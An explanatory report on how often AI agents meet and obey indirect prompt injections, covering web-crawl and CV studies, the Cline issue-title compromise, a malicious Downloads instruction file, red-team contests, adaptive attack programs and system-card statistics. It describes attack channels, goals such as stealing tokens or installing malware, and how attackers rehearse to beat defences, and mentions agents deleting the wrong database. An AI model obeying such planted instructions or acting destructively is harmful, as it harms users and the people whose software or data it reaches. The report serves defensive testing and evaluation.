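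The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates making up 95% of the injections. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Some of the repetition came from single sites, such as one template that appeared 1,262 times on the same site. Another template appeared on 1,018 sites, half of the total.

### What the text was for

Most of the injections had purposes other than theft. Khodayari and colleagues labelled each injection with one or more purposes. They labelled 8,894 as attempts to disrupt AI systems, nearly all by making them produce garbage. They also found 4,093 that tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 1,521 that promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. In 3,096, a purpose was to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word.

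Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets or a system prompt, and 157 tried to get the model to run or output a damaging command, which together make up about 1% of the collection. If the same share holds in Common Crawl alone, roughly one page in ten million contains an injection with the kind of goal most security tests use.

The team classes garbage requests as offensive, but that label is debatable when the site's own operator wrote the text. These requests mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, and an operator who feeds such a program random numbers may only want to keep it off the site. The same text can still spoil the work of an agent that a user has sent to read one page.

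### How often models obeyed

Khodayari's team drew 100 different injections from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. A reviewer checked every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

| Format of the page | Obeyed, all models | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
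| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. The team suggests that HTML and snapshots preserve clues that the instruction is hidden, while plain text makes it look like any other sentence on the page.

Many runs with HTML and raw responses failed because the page was too long for the model. These failures explain little of the gap, since excluding them raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. Whether the injection reached the model may matter more. Converting a page to plain text removes its headers and code comments, so the model wouldn't have seen an injection placed there. If the sample included such cases, the rate among plain-text injections that the models read was higher than 3.9%.

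These rates are for summarisation by models without tools, so they don't show whether a full agent would have gone on to send an email or run a command. Obeying the instructions was also often harmless, as when a model switched to German.

### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task, and they advise defenders to look for such overrides first. The 99% partly reflects their search phrases, which they built around overrides, changes of role and requests for hidden information. They call their count a lower bound and acknowledge that they may have missed implicit, disguised and non-English injections, as well as text in images.

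A phrase search can greatly overstate the share of attacks that are crude. Suppose the web holds 100 crude attacks and 100 subtle ones, and the search finds 90 of the crude attacks and 5 of the subtle ones. About 95% of the collected attacks would be crude, compared with half of those on the web.

A public crawl also misses email, private code repositories, pages behind a login, and any attack that a malicious site shows only to visitors it identifies as AI agents. Security companies can see some of what a crawl misses. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported injections in its own network data, including the first case it had observed of text meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer.

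Private channels, such as CVs sent to recruiters, can be very different from the public web. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. Its detector looked for text that a person couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page, rather than for particular phrases. A language model then judged whether the author had hidden the text to manipulate screening. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

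More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instruction. Their hidden text listed skills or made-up experience. Some applicants did this as early as 2019, probably to fool keyword-matching software. PromptArmor and PromptGuard, two detectors designed for explicit commands, caught 7 and 5 of a sample of 100 confirmed cases. A search like the one on Common Crawl would probably have missed most of these cases too.

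If indirect prompt injection requires a planted instruction, hidden keywords don't count. Under that narrower definition, the shares reported by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues imply about 140 CVs with injections, or 700 per million, compared with 8 per million web pages. The team estimates that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms, far too few to explain a nearly ninetyfold difference. Job applicants have an obvious motive and a good idea of who will read the document, which people writing web pages usually lack.

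### Google's study and the 32% rise

Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google published a similar study, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. They also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and whether it looked out of place on the page. People reviewed the results at the end.

The team found pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and text meant to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. These looked to the team like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The team saw few signs of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

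The team repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so the rise might be chance if it was from 25 cases to 33, but probably not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. A change in which pages Common Crawl visited could also have contributed.

Trends may differ between channels. In the longer of the two CV datasets, the share of CVs with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. But in August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools aimed at AI agents. This fits Google's forecast that attacks will become more frequent and more sophisticated, though it doesn't show how many attacks there are.

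### Real attacks on deployed agents

The best-documented case involves Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Its developers used an AI agent to sort the project's GitHub issues. Khan (2026) reported in *Clinejection* that from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited this agent to publish malicious versions of Cline. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that opening an issue was enough to start the agent, which had broad permissions to run commands and edit files.

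On 17 February, an unauthorised party published an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages.

Khan's work was a demonstration, tested only on a copy of the project according to a statement in the AI Incident Database, but the release was a real attack. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* attributes the theft of the publishing credentials to an injection in an issue title. The release came eight days after the end of the period Khan gives, so if the injection was the route, the attacker must have taken the credentials before that period ended, and they must still have worked.

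The attacker needed no more access than attackers have in WASP, but the attack otherwise differed from most tests. Every new issue started the agent automatically, so no user had to send it to the malicious text. The attack also harmed people who had never used the agent but had used the software whose publishing credentials the agent could reach.

A second reported attack did less damage. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company Forever Security found a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but told coding agents to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to a user's accounts. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It couldn't determine how the file arrived, but suspects that a compromised website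 made the browser download it. In the company's own tests, the attack worked on both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

### Researchers' demonstrations

Researchers find many more injection flaws than victims. In one demonstration, a team at Salt Labs sent an email to an account connected to the AI agent Manus. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised the team's first attempt as malicious. After trying several disguises, the team got its code to run on the server where the agent worked, and Manus warned the owner only afterwards. The code was harmless, and the flaw no longer exists. The demonstration shows that a stranger with the user's email address could have carried out this attack, but it isn't evidence of a real one.

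Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to collect public reports of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked them against the most detailed source available. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Another 72 had caused harm in real use, but only 2 of those were prompt injection. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker, and the agent had made a mistake such as deleting the wrong database.

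People notice a missing database sooner than a stolen file, so these counts don't show that injection is 31 times rarer than accidents. Victims may also keep quiet about an attack, while researchers have good reason to publish the ones they demonstrate. Even so, someone who judged the problem by published demonstrations would see it very differently from someone who looked only at known harm.

Wang, Alam and colleagues also rebuilt 12 published injection exploits and ran them on five recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exploits caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions, partly because the attack text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. Some copies also lacked a feature of the original product, such as an interface that loads images automatically, which lets data leak out. When the team revised and reran eight of the exploits, five worked on the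 older GPT-4.1-mini, and between zero and four worked on each recent model. A published exploit is therefore good evidence about the product and model that the researchers attacked, but it may not work on the next version.

### Test attacks and real attacks side by side

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a contest with 41 scenarios, which the organisers developed with help from several AI developers. They say its threat model is more permissive than usual real-world conditions, where an attacker sees little of the agent's conversation and has to find out the names of its tools. They therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

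| Source | Who plants the text | Where | How it is worded | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Someone who can write to the user's incoming data | Emails, files, messages, reviews | Fixed templates with stock phrases | Send messages or money, leak data |
| WASP | A commenter | GitLab issues, Reddit posts and comments | Commands that name the user's task | Take over or delete a project, send phishing messages |
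| Public contest | A contestant who knows the scenario | Tool results, code, screens | Written and revised by people | Harmful actions, usually concealed from the user |
| Public web | Mostly site operators | Headers, page code, hidden text | Short commands from a few templates | Disrupt, block or detect bots; promote a site |
| CVs | Job applicants | Invisible text in a PDF | Mostly keywords, with no command | Rank higher |
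| Cline | Anyone with a GitHub account | An issue title | A command to the issue-sorting agent | Publish altered software |
| Downloads folder | Unknown, perhaps through a hacked website | An instruction file for coding agents | Disguised as engineering notes | Install malware, steal session tokens |

The wording of AgentDojo's fixed templates is quite close to that of the injections that phrase searches find on the web. Their goals are closer to those of the two real attacks in the table, which tried to gain control of software or credentials. A tester who chose attack goals based on the web collection would include hardly any theft, because most of the injections in it were meant to get rid of bots. Two incidents are too few to show which goals or channels attackers prefer. How closely a test should copy any of these attacks depends on the test's purpose.

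The table also shows situations that the common tests leave out. AgentDojo and WASP both begin with a user's request, but Cline's agent started working whenever a stranger opened an issue. The two tests also score only the agent's actions, so they would miss an applicant who got a higher ranking through hidden keywords. Neither test includes a site owner who tries to drive off scrapers by getting agents to return random numbers, even though an agent that did so would fail its user.

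## Should a test copy today's attackers or use the strongest attack available?

An attack test typical of real use would contain the attacks that agents meet now, which on the public web are mostly short commands from a few templates. But a defender also has to plan for an attacker who studies the agent, chooses conditions that suit the attack and tries again after failing. An agent can pass a test made of today's attacks and still fail against this kind of attacker.

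Much of the difference comes from whether the attack can change. A tester writes a static attack in advance and doesn't change it, as with the templates in AgentDojo. An attacker revises an adaptive attack in response to how the agent or its defences behave, as the attack program in ANGLER does. Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger, because a skilled person can write a good static attack and a weak program can revise a bad attack many times without improving it.

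### The case for copying real attackers

A company that wants to predict its losses needs to know how often real attacks on its agent will succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent faces 1,000 attacks in a year. 990 are crude and succeed 0.1% of the time, and 10 come from skilled attackers and succeed 10% of the time. The company should expect 990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.1, or about two successful attacks. If it tested only the skilled attacks and applied their 10% success rate to all 1,000, it would expect 100.

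Very strong attacks can also make a test useless for choosing between defences. The revised pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI, for example, beat the defences about nine times in ten on average. When the defences nearly always fail, a developer can't tell which one would have helped against an ordinary attacker.

Testers also tend to give their strongest attackers advantages that real ones lack. Anthropic calls the threat model in its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker optimises against the test scenarios themselves and has many attempts at each. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

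### The case for the strongest attack

The same invented company would also go wrong if it tested only with crude attacks. It would predict one success a year instead of two, because skilled attacks account for half the successes although they are only 1% of the total. The mix can also change. If 200 of the 1,000 attacks were skilled, the company should expect about 21 successes. Unlike floods, attackers have a reason to change their methods when a defence blocks the old ones.

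A fixed set of attacks can give little warning of this. In their placement study, Guo and colleagues trained a small language model to write attacks. They rewarded it when an attack on GPT-4o succeeded, and rewarded it more when the agent also finished the user's task. They then used it against GPT-5.4, which it had never attacked, in 30 cases with attacker goals it had not trained on, and it succeeded in 33.3% of them. Three stock templates succeeded in 0%, even when placed in the locations the trained attacker had chosen. GPT-5.4 read the attack text every time, so the difference came from the wording.

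With only 30 cases, the trained attacker's true success rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Even 17% is far more than a developer would expect after seeing three zeros. Users might not have noticed the attack, since GPT-5.4 completed 88.9% of their work with or without it. An attacker trained on GPT-5.4 itself might have succeeded more often.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic cites in its warning against static benchmarks, found more generally that adaptive attacks broke defences that had passed static tests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got some adaptive attacks past their own filter. They start with standard templates, try disguised attacks if those fail, and then use a program that revises the text if those fail too. The program comes last because it uses the most resources.

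### Contests, and how far their attacks transfer

Public contests are another source of strong attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran the 41-scenario contest whose organisers treat its results as an upper bound on vulnerability. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

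These rates average over everything the contestants tried, including first drafts and bad ideas, so they don't measure the strongest attack. Selecting attacks can change the result a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single "very strong" attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, more than nine times the contest rate. The scenarios and scoring probably differed too, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

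Contestants also kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that more time would have produced more successful attacks. A criminal who expected to steal more than $40,000 would have reason to try harder than the contestants did. Even if a strong attack takes skill to find, people with little skill may be able to reuse it. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

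Gray Swan then took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on all 13 models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it would be against direct attacks. The 44% to 81% range may come from only about 100 successful attacks on Opus 4.5, if contestants spread their attempts evenly across the models.

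Guo's trained attacker is a partial exception, since it learned by attacking GPT-4o and then succeeded against the more resistant GPT-5.4. It may have transferred better than Gray Swan's attacks because it wrote new text for each case, whereas Gray Swan replayed old attacks.

Contestants in the first phase of Microsoft's LLMail-Inject sent all of their roughly 371,000 emails to one kind of simulated assistant, while Gray Swan's contestants averaged about 6,600 attempts per scenario. A contest as narrow as LLMail-Inject can test one set of defences thoroughly, but it can't reveal weaknesses in a coding agent. Its attacks still transferred to GPT-5, a newer model that had resisted nearly all the attacks in existing agent benchmarks.

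### When more attacks produce a weaker defence

Developers also use successful attacks to retrain their agents, but a larger collection of attacks can give a worse defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a November 2026 study that found this in three of its four set-ups. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack programs against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They retrained a copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

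| Attack program | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked (27.5%) |

The researchers think part of the reason is repetition. An attack program that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks, so thousands of successes may be rewordings of a few ideas. Both programs had checks to enforce variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so a program could pass them by changing capital letters.

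The evidence is limited. In any one comparison, a gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be due to chance, and the team chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The team also doesn't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

The team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack program an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models tested. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. A developer who published only the first result would make the defence look much stronger to users.

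### Putting the attacker's limits in the threat model

The strongest attack available depends on the attacker's budget, knowledge and number of attempts, which a tester can specify in a threat model. The tester then looks for the strongest attack within those limits. This keeps the attacker realistic without assuming that they will keep using old templates.

The number of attempts needs the most care, because attackers can rehearse. Someone who wants to post a malicious comment on a forum can install the same browser agent at home, try thousands of comments on a copy of the page and post only the best one, so the forum's moderators see a single comment. Anthropic's point about detection therefore applies to attacks on the real target but much less to rehearsals with a product that anyone can buy.

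An attacker who leaves a comment can't rehearse with the victim's own files, the victim's request or a company's private instructions to its agent. A fair test would let an attack program practise freely on one set of tasks, then allow it one or two attempts on tasks it hasn't seen. Guo's test on GPT-5.4 comes fairly close, except that the attacker had practised on a different model.

A single comment can also reach many agents, so a low success rate per agent may be good enough for the attacker. If 1,000 agents read the comment and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect two successes.

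### Repeated attempts in a system card

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from another Gray Swan contest. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. These results don't apply to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

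If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 5 this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, compared with the 2.0% that Anthropic measured. Rounding can't explain the difference, since a rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would still give 2.2%. Other results show the same pattern, some much more strongly:

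| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate for one attempt | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, contest attacks | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, contest attacks | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, contest attacks | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
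| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 10 | 3.7% | 31% | 8.5% |

The measured rates are lower because successes cluster in scenarios that are easy to break, while others resist however often the attacker tries. The Opus 5 figures would fit an extreme case in which attacks succeeded on 5.6% of attempts in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 27. The average success rate would then be 0.2% for one attempt and about 2.1% for 15. In the vulnerable scenario, though, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 58% of the time. Other patterns would fit too, but this one shows why a low average may not reassure a user whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario.

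Anthropic's computer-use test, in which the agent operates a graphical interface, had this pattern. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in the same scenario, where the attack worked 7.5% of the time.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can also differ greatly for the same model. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success within 200 attempts. The first figure estimates the chance that one random attempt succeeds. The second is closer to what an attacker who can rehearse should expect, because they can keep the attempt that worked and use it on the real target.

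Neither test used the strongest possible attack on Opus 5. The contest attacks were static, and the selection favoured those that worked on several models. In the coding test, the attack program had trained on the same 40 scenarios but with earlier models, so it was better adapted to the tasks than to Opus 5.

### What zero successes can show

In the card's browser-use tests, Anthropic gave its attackers ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded when the software ran in auto mode. This mode checks incoming text for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder reported the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

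A run of zeros still allows a true rate above zero. If attackers could break a share p of all scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of finding none of these in a random sample of 129 would be (1 − p)¹²⁹. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower it to about 0.23%, but that would be wrong because attempts on the same scenario aren't independent.

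The 2.3% figure is also valid only if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of real browser use, which they aren't. Anthropic curated them and made sure the agent always saw the attack. The professional attackers may make the test harder than ordinary use, and missing tasks could make it easier, but no formula can correct for either.

The title in The Decoder also credits Opus 5 with a result that is mostly due to auto mode. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 5 and 81 for the older Opus 4.8. With auto mode, they broke none for Opus 5 and one for Opus 4.8. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how safe Opus 5 would be in software without Anthropic's checks. Anthropic says its attackers refined their attacks against the model but does not mention feedback from auto mode. An attacker who could see which texts auto mode blocked might do better.

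### Choosing a test for a decision

To forecast losses, a company should use the attacks its agent is likely to meet, in their likely proportions. It should include skilled attacks even if they are rare, because they can cause a large share of the harm. The proportions have to come from incident records and are uncertain, so a range is better than one figure. The invented company could forecast two to 21 successful attacks a year, depending on how many skilled attackers appear, and update the forecast as the mix changes.

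A fair comparison between models needs attacks that are the same for every model, hard enough to separate them and not tuned to one of them. Anthropic warns that its contest results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable, because that model was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks. Anthropic tested Claude models without extra safeguards and rival models through public services that may have included some, so safeguards can't explain Opus 5's lead. Training might explain part of it. Dziemian reports that participating developers receive attacks on their own models to train their defences, though some attacks are held back for later tests.

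A single ranking may also be no use to a buyer. These are Anthropic's results for its own models, all with extended reasoning switched on and without safeguards:

| Model | Contest attacks, 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
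| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Sonnet 5 did worst on the contest attacks and best in the browser. Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the contest attacks but was eight times as easy to hijack in the browser. Someone choosing a model for a browser agent should give the last column more weight than the first. Turning off extended reasoning also changed the results, making Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in coding (17.44%) and less vulnerable in the browser (17.8%).

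Comparing developers is even harder because they publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no figures showing how its defences held up under sustained attack. OpenAI's injection result for GPT-6 Astra comes from its own automated tests, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0%.

Before approving a defence, a developer should test it with adaptive attacks from someone who knows how it works, because attackers will study it once it is in use. An earlier test by Anthropic shows that having a safeguard isn't enough. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered in a browser. The old safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

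The developer should set the pass mark before the test and count broken scenarios as well as successful attempts. By the formula used for the browser test, the developer would need 299 randomly chosen scenarios with no successful attacks to show that attackers can break fewer than 1% of scenarios, and 2,995 to show fewer than 0.1%. The scenarios need to cover different techniques, since the PIPETTE study suggests that thousands of attacks may repeat a few ideas. The developer also has to measure how many tasks the agent still completes. Under one attack in that study, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 58% for the agent PIPETTE protected.
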